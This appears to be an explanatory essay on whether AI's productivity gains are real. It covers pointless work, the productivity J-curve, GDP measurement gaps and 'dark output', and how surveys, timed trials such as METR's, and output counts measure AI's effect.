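Rule-makers could set requirements relative to whatever is possible. According to a disputed claim, the US nuclear regulator once defined a safe power plant as one that was no cheaper than the alternatives, because a cheaper plant could afford more safety measures. Under a rule like that, any saving goes into meeting stricter requirements. Contests for a fixed prize have a similar problem. But most rules set a fixed requirement, such as a form to complete or a pass mark for a course.

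The option that worried him most was to demand what AI cannot do, mainly turning up in person. Applying to an ordinary local university could become much easier, but attending it could become worse. Applicants only have to be good enough, and the standard will rise slowly. Once enrolled, they could face more compulsory classroom hours because physical presence is hard to fake. He expected something similar in pointless office jobs. If the real purpose of a job is to have someone there, software that lets the worker finish at home by lunchtime defeats that purpose, and her employer may call her back to the office.

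Mowshowitz wrote with GPT-4 in mind and was deeply sceptical that AI would improve as fast as its advocates claimed. It has since improved very fast, and agents now carry out whole tasks that GPT-4 could only help with, which makes the technical half of his escape more plausible than he thought. The other half is about how quickly organisations adopt the tools and find new things to demand, and better models do not settle that.

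### The argument step by step

People who doubt the value of AI-assisted work rarely spell out their reasoning in full. It needs something like these steps:

1. Much paid work is pointless.
2. People use AI mainly on that work.
3. The time AI frees fills up with more pointless work.
4. So the time AI saves adds little value.

The argument depends almost entirely on the claim about freed time. Suppose AI saves a company's staff 100 hours a week, all of them on useless tasks. If the staff spend those hours on useful work, the company gains 100 hours of useful work, the same as if AI had saved the time on something important. Pointless tasks may even be the best place to start with AI, because an error in a document that nobody uses does no harm. But if new forms fill all 100 hours, the gain is zero, even if AI saved the time by speeding up work that patients or customers badly needed.

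Where people use AI matters more when the benefit is better work or more of it, rather than saved time. In the Argentine trial by Cruces and colleagues, AI made people's answers much better but saved them almost no time. Better answers are worth a lot to a café owner with a real problem, but nothing to an office that files them unread. Similarly, an extra pull request or sales pitch has value only if somebody has a use for it. For these benefits, the argument does depend on the work itself being pointless.

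The experiments with customers show that the second step cannot be true of every use of AI, since a shopper who gets an answer and buys a coat had a use for the answer. It could still be true of most office use, where customers rarely see the work.

The argument also blurs together three claims about what AI does to pointless work, and they have very different implications.

The most optimistic version of this case is that AI relieves people of pointless work. If someone has to write a useless report, AI lets her spend less time on it. The report is still useless, but the time she saves counts in AI's favor.

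A gloomier claim is that AI preserves jobs and tasks that should not exist. When a useless task is slow and annoying, people complain until somebody asks what it is for. Once AI makes it quick, they stop complaining and the task survives. On this account the time saved is real, but it is less than the organisation could have saved by dropping the task.

The gloomiest claim is that AI multiplies pointless output. Reports now take less time to write, so managers ask for more of them, and the extra reports use up the time saved. The make-work dilemma is this claim applied to the whole economy.

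### A report that nobody reads

The analyst earns $50 an hour, and AI has cut her weekly report from five hours to two. Suppose nobody reads the report, and stopping it would affect no one outside the process.

| What happens to the report | Reports a week | Her hours on reports | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| She writes it by hand | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| She writes it with AI | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| She uses AI and her manager asks for more | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |
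| She uses AI and her manager asks for many more | 4 | 8 | −3 |
| Her manager cancels it | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose an employee paid $50 an hour spends five hours a week writing a useless report, and AI cuts that to two. The three hours saved are real, and her employer could truthfully report a 60% time saving. But cancelling the report would save all five hours, and the company still pays her $100 a week, or about $5,200 a year, to write it. A trial that compares writing with and without AI cannot detect this waste, because both groups write the report.

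The waste may be larger, since a report usually needs other people's help. If four colleagues each spend 15 minutes a week sending her figures, an AI that drafts her text saves them no time. Cancelling the report would also save them a combined hour, bringing the total to six hours.

If AI cuts the time she spends on each report by a fraction *s*, the whole saving is gone once she writes 1/(1 − *s*) times as many. For her, *s* is 0.6, so the limit is two and a half reports a week. Beyond that, she spends more time on useless reports than she did before she had AI. A faster tool raises the limit, and at a 90% saving her manager would have to ask for ten reports a week to cancel out the benefit.

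The worry is that AI keeps pointless work going by weakening managers' incentive to cancel it. Suppose a manager paid $100 an hour would need ten hours to find out whether anyone needs the report and get everyone to agree to drop it. Before AI, cancelling the report would have paid back that $1,000 in four weeks. With AI, it would take ten weeks, so cancelling would still be worthwhile but easier to put off. If an agent one day writes the whole report and the analyst spends only six minutes checking it, the payback would take almost four years, and a busy manager would sensibly leave the report alone.

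By then, however, the report wastes only $5 of her time a week. Automation hides the biggest opportunity when the tool does half the job, and that opportunity shrinks as the tool improves. For single tasks, at least, propping up pointless work seems to be a temporary problem, provided that her manager doesn't ask for more and her colleagues don't have to keep supplying information for the report.

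A whole job is different, because the wage does not shrink with the workload. If everything the analyst did was useless, and AI cut her work from 40 hours a week to 16, her employer would still pay her $2,000 a week. She might enjoy the 24 hours of rest at her desk, although the people who wrote to Graeber were mostly miserable about having to pretend to work. Cancelling the job would free all 40 hours but end her pay, and other people would benefit only if she went on to do something useful. Graeber proposed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, so that people could afford to leave jobs like this. Without something like it, she has a strong reason to keep quiet about how little there is to do.

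### Why would anyone keep paying for it?

An economist would first object that a company full of useless staff has higher costs than its rivals, so it should lose business until it gets rid of them. One commenter on Graeber's essay, otherwise sympathetic to it, argued from the left that private companies hire people because those people make them money, so any explanation of bullshit jobs has to be at least partly economic.

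Competition does remove some pointless work, but mainly work that is useless to the employer. A lobbyist who wins a subsidy is worth his salary to his company, even if taxpayers lose more than the company gains. Competition also does little about paperwork that the law requires of everyone, because the company's rivals have to fill it in too. The objection works best against flunkies and taskmasters, who cost their employer money and bring in none. Managerial feudalism is meant to explain these jobs, so they should be most common where competition is weak, in public bodies and in large companies with comfortable profits. Even there, money eventually runs out, and AI could make that happen sooner if it lets a ten-person start-up build what used to take a corporation.

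Mass layoffs are an imperfect test of whether jobs matter. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the company shed well over half its staff and the site kept running, which some people took as proof that most of the jobs had been pointless. But a website can run for a long time on what its former staff built, and the effects of losing lawyers or salespeople might show up years later, as a lawsuit or a lost client.

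People can also mistake work whose use is hard to see for work that has none. Graeber relied on workers' own judgement, and a worker may be badly placed to judge. Someone who reconciles two databases in a bank may never meet the customer whose mortgage goes through on time as a result. People who get departments to talk to each other often look useless to outsiders, but large organisations can stop functioning without them. Safety records mostly go unread until there is an accident. Some dull work also trains the person who does it. An analyst might learn the business by writing a report that nobody reads, in which case she would lose some of that training whether the report was cancelled or handed to AI.

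People can also overrate their own jobs, since someone who enjoys well-paid work has good reasons to believe in it. Graeber's vanishing test is flawed here because it asks what would happen if a whole occupation disappeared, while companies decide whether to have a little more or a little less of something. A country with no corporate lawyers would have trouble enforcing contracts, but it might do fine with half as many. Nurses are indispensable, yet an hour a nurse spends copying the same details into a third form may achieve nothing. AI usually saves people an hour here and there, so what matters is how useful that hour was, and the usefulness of the occupation is a poor guide to that.

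A third explanation of the waste is Goodhart's law, which does not depend on idle managers or a frightened ruling class. The law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. An organisation starts with a sensible goal, finds a number that tracks it and keeps pushing the number up long after this has stopped helping the goal.

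One of Mowshowitz's readers gave the example of a software company whose service works 99.9% of the time, which means it is down for about nine hours a year. Its customers need nothing better, but they ask for 99.99%, or less than an hour of downtime a year, because a competitor advertises it. Reaching that level costs ten times as much and slows down work on the product. Everyone involved behaves reasonably, and the sales team closes its deals. But a much larger team of engineers spends its days on something the customers do not need, and few of those engineers would say they had a bullshit job.

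Another commenter on Graeber's essay, who prepared students for exams, described having bigger classes and less time with students than before. The commenter also had to produce far more data to get the same funding. The teaching is useful, and the data may once have helped someone spot a failing school, but the amount of data had grown with no visible benefit to the students. Useful jobs that include some apparently useless work seem more common than entirely useless jobs, and they fit better with the surveys in which most people say their work is worth something.

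If targets are the main source of waste, AI's effect depends on how people use it. A company that uses AI to reach 99.99% uptime cheaply will probably find its competitor advertising 99.999%, and a school that can generate its data in minutes may be asked for more. But AI could also help a manager check which customers noticed an outage, or which reports anyone opened in the past year. The analyst's manager would gain more from that check, which could save five hours a week, than from the drafting tool, which saves three. Companies mostly buy drafting tools, perhaps because buying one doesn't require anyone to admit that a report is useless.

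## The case that the value is real but late or uncounted

Economists who expect AI's gains to come later think a firm gets little from a new technology until it has changed how it works, which takes years. Cancelling a useless report, for example, takes much longer than buying a chatbot. Others think some of the gains have already arrived in forms that GDP does not include. People often combine the two explanations, but late gains should eventually raise measured productivity, while uncounted gains may never do so.

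### Solow's paradox

Hopes of a late payoff from AI rest largely on what happened with computers. In 1987 the American economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Growth in US output per hour did slow, from 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*.

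Growth in output per hour then picked up, from 1.4% a year to 2.7% in 1995–2005, according to Hazan (2026) in *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* Ten years at the higher rate left output per hour about 14% above where the lower rate would have taken it. Electricity took even longer. Hazan cites the economic historian Paul David, who found that factories had electric dynamos from the 1880s but that the gains appeared in the productivity figures only in the 1920s. Steam-powered factories had several floors because a system of shafts drove all the machines. Electric motors made a better, single-storey layout possible, but owners had to rebuild to get it.

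Another explanation for Solow's paradox is that computers were not everywhere. Triplett (1999) included it in his review of the common explanations, *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, since computers were a fairly small part of the economy's equipment. The same may be true of AI. Carollo and colleagues found that most American firms use it lightly or not at all, so large national gains are unlikely at this level of use.

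The computer-era surge in productivity growth also faded. In a 2022 conference talk, *The Productivity J-Curve*, Syverson showed that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey points out that the surge lasted barely a decade and was largely confined to the United States. Other rich countries had computers too, so waiting was not enough to produce a surge.

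### The productivity J-curve

Syverson's talk came from joint work that modelled the delay. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which spread through the whole economy, keep improving and lead to other inventions. A firm has to develop new procedures and train its staff to use one well. These are intangible assets, which have value but no physical form. Building them takes hours that the firm could have spent on things to sell, and most of these assets never appear in its measured output. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and rises later, tracing a J.

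Suppose a firm has 100 staff who each work 2,000 hours a year and together produce $20 million of value added a year, or $100 an hour. For two years, the firm moves 5% of everyone's time to redesigning the work around AI. The new procedures then raise output by 2.5% for five years, after which they are out of date.

| Period | Hours worked a year | Measured value added a year | Measured output per hour |
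|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200,000 | $20 million | $100 |
| Two years of redesign | 200,000 | $19 million | $95 |
| Five years of payoff | 200,000 | $20.5 million | $102.50 |

During the redesign, official productivity falls by 5% because the staff are producing about $1 million worth of procedures a year instead of goods, although they are working as well as before. When the payoff starts, measured productivity jumps by almost 8%, about three times the real improvement. Over the seven years, the firm gives up $2 million and gets back $2.5 million, a return of 6% to 7% a year.

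Whether productivity dips depends on where the time for the redesign comes from. If staff do the work in hours that AI has saved them, sales do not fall and productivity looks flat. Most of the executives in the survey of nearly 6,000 reported no effect, which is what they would see either in that case or if AI had done nothing.

The size of the dip also depends on what the staff build. Under the United Nations rules for national accounts, software that a firm writes for its own use counts as investment, valued at what it cost to make. So if the staff had spent their 5% writing software, there would be little or no dip. But Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Software Eating the World?* that statisticians treat much of the spending on reorganisation as a running cost, even when the benefit lasts for years.

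Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson also derived a formula for the error in measured productivity growth. In simplified notation:

true growth − measured growth = *h* × *s* × (*i* − *k*)

Here *h* is the hidden investment that goes with each dollar of visible investment in the technology, *s* is visible investment as a share of output, *i* is the growth rate of visible investment, and *k* is the growth rate of the capital stock. If *h* is 3, *s* is 1%, and investment grows by 40% a year while the stock grows by 20%, official figures understate productivity growth by 0.6 percentage points a year. If investment growth later drops to 10% while the stock still grows by 20%, they overstate it by 0.3 points. The error disappears once investment and the stock grow at the same rate.

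Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied this idea to the AI of 2017. US growth had slowed from 2.72% a year in 2000–07 to 2.17% in 2010–17, a shortfall worth about $107 billion in 2017. Companies' visible AI investment was $26–39 billion, so hidden investment would have had to be 2.7 to 4.1 times as large to explain the whole gap that year. The researchers thought this was plausible because an earlier study had found that investors valued each dollar of computer equipment at up to about $12. They conceded that AI investment before 2017 was too small to explain much of the slowdown.

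The weak point in these estimates is *h*, which nobody can observe. Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred it from the amount by which a company's market value exceeds the value of its recorded assets. But investors also pay extra for monopoly power, and they are sometimes too optimistic, so this method would overestimate hidden capital in a bubble.

The payoff from computers and software has also been slow to outweigh the cost. In the published version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting the hidden investment would put US total factor productivity 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017. An earlier version put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004. So the gap was still widening, by about 0.35 percentage points a year, several decades after computers reached offices.

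### A dip in real factories

Manufacturing data from before ChatGPT provide direct evidence of a productivity dip. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about their AI use in 2017 and 2021. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity. A second method, which estimates the effect only for plants whose decision to use AI depended on having staff with AI skills, gave a loss of about 44%. McElheran and colleagues warned against applying that figure to digitally advanced firms that were ready for AI.

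The early adopters later did better. Among younger plants, the same difference in AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. But these gains were measured only among plants that survived, so they probably overstate AI's benefit by leaving out plants that adopted it, went through the dip and closed before recovering.

McElheran and colleagues also partly disagree with the original account of the dip, because they think adopters really did lose output. Stocks of unfinished goods grew and plants shed workers. Older plants dropped management routines that had served them well, which explained about half of their productivity loss. A plant that has disrupted a good production line has to make up that loss before it comes out ahead, whereas a firm building hidden assets is gaining something even in its bad years.

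### What GDP does not count

Unlike delayed gains, uncounted output will not necessarily appear in the statistics with time. *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026) reports the Nobel laureate Michael Spence, who has taken this view furthest, as saying that the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the statistics. Whether he is right depends on how statisticians treat particular kinds of work.

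The simplest case is an **internal report**, such as the analyst's. Under the European accounting rules in *Output (P.1)*, statisticians do not record services that a workplace both produces and uses up within the same period. A report therefore adds to measured output only through the sales it helps the firm make, however good it is, and an unread report rightly adds nothing.

A **better service at an unchanged price** is harder to measure. Statisticians usually measure the quantity of a service by dividing what customers spent by a price index. Suppose a tutor charges $40 an hour before and after she starts using AI to prepare much better lessons. Spending and price are unchanged, so the recorded quantity is too, and the statistics miss her pupils' gain. Statisticians adjust the prices of some goods for quality. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) notes that the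 US price index for computers fell by about three-quarters between 2005 and 2018, because it tracks the price of a machine with fixed characteristics. But lessons have no measure of quality equivalent to processor speed. If the tutor's customer is a business, part of the benefit may still be counted in what that business sells.

The third case is a **government service**. A permit office usually has no sales, so statisticians often value its output at what it costs to run, which is mostly wages. Suppose 20 clerks on $50,000 a year issue 10,000 permits, for a recorded output of $1 million. If AI lets 16 clerks issue the same permits, recorded output falls to $800,000 and output per clerk stays at $50,000, even though taxpayers save $200,000. If all 20 stay and issue 12,500 permits, recorded output is still $1 million. Some statistical offices, including Britain's, avoid part of this problem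 by directly counting things like surgical operations and pupils.

Under these rules, cutting a pointless job raises measured productivity in a firm but not in a government office. Suppose one of the 100 people in the $20 million firm does nothing that affects its sales. If the firm cuts the job, value added stays the same, because the wage becomes profit. Hours fall to 198,000, and output per hour rises by 1%, from $100 to about $101. But if the permit office cuts a clerk whom nobody needed, its recorded output falls by her $50,000 wage. Its measured productivity does not change, and GDP falls by the same $50,000, though the public has lost nothing.

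Official figures treat a useless private job as a waste of hours, but they value public-sector work at cost, which amounts to assuming that every job is worth its wage. A gain from AI in a government office can therefore go uncounted, and so can the waste that AI was hiding. GDP also leaves out rest at work in both sectors.

### Dark output

The boldest claims are about tasks that firms used to buy from suppliers and now do in-house with AI. *AI Dark Output*, by the AI industry analysts SemiAnalysis, uses "dark output" to mean valuable AI work that official statistics miss or badly distort. It suggests that dark output could eventually make up most economic activity. Some of it is work that people used to sell, and some is work that nobody bothered to do until AI made it cheap.

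In one of the main examples, SemiAnalysis calculates that GDP falls by $9,990 when a company stops buying a $10,000 human resources service from an outside provider and does the same work itself with $10 of AI. The calculation leaves out the effect on the buyer. GDP counts value added, so a service that one business buys from another is already subtracted from the buyer's total. If the company sells $1 million of goods and buys nothing else, and neither supplier buys anything, GDP is $1 million in both cases.

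| Value added by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The company | $990,000 | $999,990 |
| The human resources provider | $10,000 | $0 |
| The AI provider | $0 | $10 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

When a company uses AI to do a task it used to buy from a provider, GDP does not change. The provider's staff no longer spend hours on the task, so output per hour rises, and if they find other work, GDP rises too. Competition might force the company to pass the saving on through lower prices, but statisticians should then record the lower prices, and real output should hold up. This matters because so much office work could move in-house this way. The United Nations' *Enterprises, establishments and industries* lists record-keeping, hiring, staff training and sales promotion among the services that a firm can either produce itself or buy in.

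The argument is much stronger when the buyer is a household, because household purchases count in GDP as final spending. SemiAnalysis gives the example of a basic will, which fell in price from $400 to $150 over 30 years and might now cost 50 cents of AI use. If a family uses AI instead of a lawyer, the $150 fee leaves GDP. The family will probably spend the difference on something else, such as a few meals out, and GDP will end up about where it was. The family then has both the will and the meals, but GDP includes only the meals and the 50 cents. Unpaid cooking and childcare are missing from GDP for a similar reason, and SemiAnalysis acknowledges that its own estimates also leave them out.

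The value of new work is the most speculative part. SemiAnalysis imagines a literature review that used to cost $2,000 and now costs $2, so people order one before every project. Someone who orders 50 a year gets $100,000 worth at the old price. But she never paid $2,000 for those reviews, so each must be worth less than that to her, and perhaps not much more than $2. Inside a company, the review also has to lead to something like a better product or a quicker sale before anyone outside benefits. Much of that benefit would show up in GDP.

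SemiAnalysis puts the first kind of dark output at $1.5 trillion, but this is the labour cost of tasks that AI could plausibly take over or speed up. The firm itself says the figure does not measure missing output, and most of its evidence shows AI helping workers rather than replacing them. Computing and mathematical work accounts for 37% of the use of Anthropic's models, yet investment in software has not risen above its earlier trend. SemiAnalysis treats this as an early sign of dark output, but the pointless-work view explains it equally well, since AI may be writing code that nobody needs.

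The better-established gaps concern the companies that supply AI. Fortune (2025) reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI had added about $160 billion to the US economy since 2022, of which official GDP included only $45 billion. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* explains one cause. Finished servers enter the country at a price that includes the work of Nvidia's American designers, and statisticians subtract the whole price as an import. Korinek and McKelvey, in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, estimate that US production of AI, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025. These arguments concern how much AI the country makes, so a chatbot writing unread reports would add as much to Korinek and McKelvey's total as one writing useful reports.

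### Why "later" is not enough

Delay is hard to test as an explanation because it fits any disappointing figure. Computers took perhaps fifteen years to show up in the statistics and electricity about forty, so a believer can wait a long time without admitting a mistake. The starting date is also flexible. In 2018 Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought the economy could be entering the period when AI would noticeably affect the productivity figures, but most people now count from ChatGPT's release. History is a biased guide as well, because people remember the technologies that succeeded, and expensive failures also begin with a dip in productivity.

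By early 2026, people who believed the productivity gains from AI were real but delayed disagreed about whether they had arrived. Fortune (2026) reported that Erik Brynjolfsson had declared the productivity take-off visible, while Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote "Maybe not" about the J-curve.

A real gain can arrive too late to justify the investment. If the firm that redesigned its work had to wait five extra years for the same payoff, its return would drop from between 6% and 7% a year to less than 3%, and it would have done better to leave the money in a bank paying 4%.

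Uncounted benefits raise a similar problem. If a user would pay $100 a month for a chatbot that costs her $20, she gets a real benefit worth $80. But the company that runs the chatbot cannot use that $80 to pay for data centres, and the government cannot tax it. Hazan reports that four large technology companies spent more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in a year. They need revenue to recover that money, however much users benefit.

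Missing output may not be a large enough explanation, either. Computers and the internet also brought many free or improved services, but earlier work by Syverson, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found that this kind of mismeasurement was probably too small to explain the productivity slowdown. Correcting the accounts can also change the level of GDP without changing its growth much. According to SemiAnalysis, a 2013 revision that counted research as investment added about $3.6 trillion to US output over the 1990s, but the addition was spread so evenly that growth rose only slightly.

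### What would count against it

The claim that the gains are delayed can be tested once someone gives them a size and a date. Hazan collects several forecasts that do this. The economist Philippe Aghion and his co-authors expect AI to add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, or roughly 8–14% in total. Daron Acemoglu expects a total gain of about 0.53% over ten years, in a 2024 estimate based on the abilities of earlier models. By the mid-2030s at least one of these forecasts should look badly wrong. If productivity growth by then is no faster than it was before AI, Aghion's forecast will have failed, and another comparison with electricity should not excuse it.

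Some tests of the J-curve could come sooner. If the theory is right, firms that redesigned their work should eventually pull ahead of similar firms that only bought the tools. If they hadn't after about five years, that would count heavily against the theory. The formula also implies that measured productivity growth should speed up once AI investment grows more slowly than the stock of AI capital. If investment slowed in this way for a few years and productivity growth did not speed up, that would suggest the hidden assets were never worth much.

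Profits should also give an early hint of AI's value, especially at companies that use AI rather than sell it. In February 2026 Slok saw no sign of AI in the profit margins or earnings forecasts of large American companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) have proposed tracking a range of indicators to see whether AI's effects spread beyond investment into employment and productivity.

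Uncounted output is harder to test for with official statistics, but researchers can often count it directly. If AI has made a permit office more productive, the office should issue more permits per clerk or issue them faster, even if the gain doesn't appear in GDP. If AI does households' legal work for pennies, they should be making more wills or spending less on lawyers. If measures like these don't change where people use AI most, there is probably no missing output.

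## How productivity effects are measured and what each measure misses

Economists measure AI's effect on productivity at several levels, from asking workers how much time they saved to dividing a country's output by its hours worked. The measures closest to the task are the most precise, but they don't distinguish useful work from useless work. If an analyst uses AI to write two and a half reports in the five hours that one used to take, these measures show the same gain whether clients buy the reports or nobody reads them.

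| Measure | Clients buy the reports | Nobody reads the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Time she says she saves | Three hours a report | Three hours a report |
| Time on a clock | 60% less per report | 60% less per report |
| Number of reports | Up 150% | Up 150% |
| An outcome someone values | More clients with an answer | No change |
| Revenue per worker | Up | No change |
| Her pay and hours | Perhaps higher pay eventually | No change |
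| National productivity | Up, by far too little to notice | No change |

Only measures of outcomes that someone outside the process values can distinguish the two cases. Many other things also affect sales, wages and GDP, so a real effect of AI on them is easy to miss.

### Reported time saved

The cheapest method is to ask people how much time AI saves them. A survey covers many occupations, including tasks that no researcher would think of testing. But workers have to estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI. A worker may remember that a report took two hours with AI, but her estimate that it would otherwise have taken five is a guess.

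Such guesses can swing a lot. Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, surveys software developers. The share who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Coding tools improved greatly over that time, so the true saving is unlikely to have collapsed.

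The drop may also have happened because developers started comparing AI with last year's AI instead of with no AI, or because different people answered. The ten-hour cut-off also exaggerates small shifts. If most developers went from saying eleven hours to saying nine, the share above ten would fall sharply, although the average saving would fall by less than a fifth.

Some of the drop may be real, because somebody has to check the extra code. Engineering leaders told Atlassian that they spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did, and only 28% of respondents reported noticeably less friction than before AI. Harris (2026), in *‘Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes’*, also described growing frustration with the tools. Atlassian has a commercial interest in both findings, since large savings help it sell AI features and friction helps it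 sell software for the work around coding.

A gain from AI can mean faster work or more valuable output. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and company founders. The median answer on speed was that AI made their work three times as fast. The medians were between 1.4 and 2 on questions about the value of what they produced, such as how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them.

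One person can truthfully give both kinds of answer. For example, a programmer who used to fill a 40-hour week with meetings and bug fixes may now also be able to build dashboards (screens of live charts).

| Task | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A week's meetings | 20 | 20 |
| A week's bug fixes | 20 | 10 |
| One dashboard | 20 | 1 |

Her old week now takes 30 hours instead of 40, so she is 1.33 times as fast at her old work. She spends five of the ten hours saved on 50% more bug fixes and the other five on five dashboards. Without AI, this new week would have taken 150 hours (100 for the dashboards, 30 for bug fixes and 20 for her other work), so she is 3.75 times as fast at what she does now. But she would never have spent 20 hours on a dashboard. If each dashboard is worth about as much to her team as the bugs she could have fixed in the same hour, her new week is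 worth 60 of her old hours, or 1.5 times her old week.

METR (2026), in a note on task substitution, expects this ordering in general, with the speed-up on old tasks smallest, the speed-up on new tasks largest, and the gain in value between them. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, call jobs like the dashboards "Cadillac tasks", because the speed-up on them far exceeds the gain in value.

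Their model assumes that a worker divides her time to get the most value from it, which rules out pointless work. If nobody needs the dashboards, the programmer's week is worth only 50 of her old hours. That is 1.25 times as much as before, less than the 1.33 times she would have got by doing more of the same work.

METR had doubts about its respondents. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Seven respondents claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions, and in the two cases where METR could look at the work, it was confident that they had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who presumably knew how inaccurate people's guesses had been in its earlier research, reported the smallest gains. METR also defined value as what the worker, her team or its leaders would find valuable, so an unread report would still count as valuable if the analyst's manager liked having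 it.

### Timed tasks

The earlier research, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), was a trial for METR that timed 16 developers on 246 tasks. The tasks were in large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had an average of five years' experience with their project, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

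Each developer listed jobs the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, task by task, whether AI was allowed. Because the list came first, nobody could look more productive by splitting one job into three. Randomising by task meant each developer worked both with and without AI. If the researchers had instead given AI to eight people and withheld it from the other eight, the result would have depended heavily on which group happened to include the fastest programmers.

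On a simple comparison of averages, tasks took 34% longer when developers could use AI. But the coin had by chance given the AI group slightly harder tasks, judging by the developers' forecasts, so Becker and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. In simplified form, their model is

log(time) = *a* + *b* × AI + *c* × log(forecast time without AI) + chance

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not. With logarithms, doubling the time on a 20-minute fix counts the same as doubling it on a two-hour one. The effect of AI is *e*^*b* − 1, which was 19% more time, so *b* was about 0.17.

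The confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from 2% to 39% more time. It barely excludes zero and the study had 16 developers, so even the direction of the effect is not certain.

The developers' own estimates were much less accurate. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Economists predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning experts 38%. A survey of these developers would have shown AI saving them time when it had slowed them down.

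Becker and colleagues thought the setting explained much of the slowdown. The developers knew the code very well, the projects averaged more than a million lines, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The result might have been different on new projects or unfamiliar code, and much better tools have since replaced the ones in the trial. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which completion times don't measure.

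Timing tasks from a software project's own to-do list is a better guide to value than timing set exercises, because somebody wanted those tasks done. But timing doesn't distinguish a bug fix that thousands of users needed from one that hardly anybody will notice.

### Why the follow-up gave only weak evidence

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial that used newer tools and included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Negative numbers mean tasks took less time with AI.

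| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimate moved from +19% to −18%, but both of the later intervals include zero. METR called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any improvement. The main problem was selection effects, the distortions that arise when the people or tasks in a study are not typical of those left out.

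More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

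Keeping a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the gain from AI. A developer might have ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. If AI halves the time on four of them and makes no difference to the other six, it cuts the total from 20 hours to 16, or 20%. If she keeps three of those four out of the trial, the trial covers only seven tasks, and AI cuts their total from 14 hours to 13, or 7%.

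Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they mostly gave up on the long ones, the remaining manual tasks would look quick and AI's measured advantage would shrink again.

AI agents have made it hard to log the time spent on each task. A developer may start an agent on one bug and work on something else while it runs. If she works on three bugs at once and each takes an hour from start to finish, she could log three hours for one hour of her day.

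METR thought its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true gain, and that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year before. That seems right for speed, but the effect on value is less clear. Some developers said they had picked different kinds of work to suit the agents, and time saved on those tasks may be worth less than it looks. Trials like this also get harder to run as AI improves, because the people who gain most from it are the least willing to be randomly assigned to work without it.

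### Fixing the task and randomising the model

One way around the refusals is to give everyone AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older model Opus 4.6. They all had the same task, which was to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that further trains an existing AI model) in eight hours of active work. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

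The trial gives participants a fixed task, so they can't hold back the jobs where AI helps most, and none of them has to work without AI. But without an unaided group, the trial can't show how much either model adds to a person working alone. The pilot's result is consistent with Opus 4.6 making people 1.5 times as fast as they would be unaided and Fable 5 making them 2.7 times as fast. It is also consistent with Opus 4.6 slowing them to 0.8 times their unaided speed and Fable 5 making them only about 1.4 times as fast.

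The pilot also tested only one task, speeding up a script. That suits an AI agent because anyone can run the script and see whether it got faster, while much office work offers no such clear feedback. The pilot measured only active human time, so it left out any hours the agent worked alone and the price of running it. METR chose the task for everyone, so the pilot could not show whether the task was worth doing. The same design could show one model beating another at writing a report that nobody reads.

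### Counts of output

Employers already have records of documents written, support tickets closed and code submitted. These are easy to count, and nobody has to guess or log anything. But AI can raise the count without raising the amount of work done, for instance by making code longer. In the first METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour of work, yet they took longer to finish. If Becker and colleagues had measured productivity by counting lines, they might have reported a large gain.

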